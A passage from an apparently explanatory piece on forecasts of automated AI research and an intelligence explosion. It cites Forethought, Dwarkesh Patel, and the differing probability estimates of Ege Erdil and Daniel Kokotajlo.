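Methods that help only at large scale would tighten the limit, because automated researchers with small experiment budgets might never see the benefit of the next advance like the transformer. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this problem. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman say that AI companies hold the data that would settle such questions.

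Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, concluded in November that AI research would accelerate rapidly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that this research consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable answers, the kind agents already solve in mathematics. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

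Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question to Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that, within three years, AI would improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He said the evidence was too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He expects companies to fully automate AI research in 2027 or soon after, and thinks weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data would then disappear quickly.

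Erdil's forecast has moved closer to Kokotajlo's. In April 2025, Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had run Epoch AI together, and the interview's first chapter was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040.
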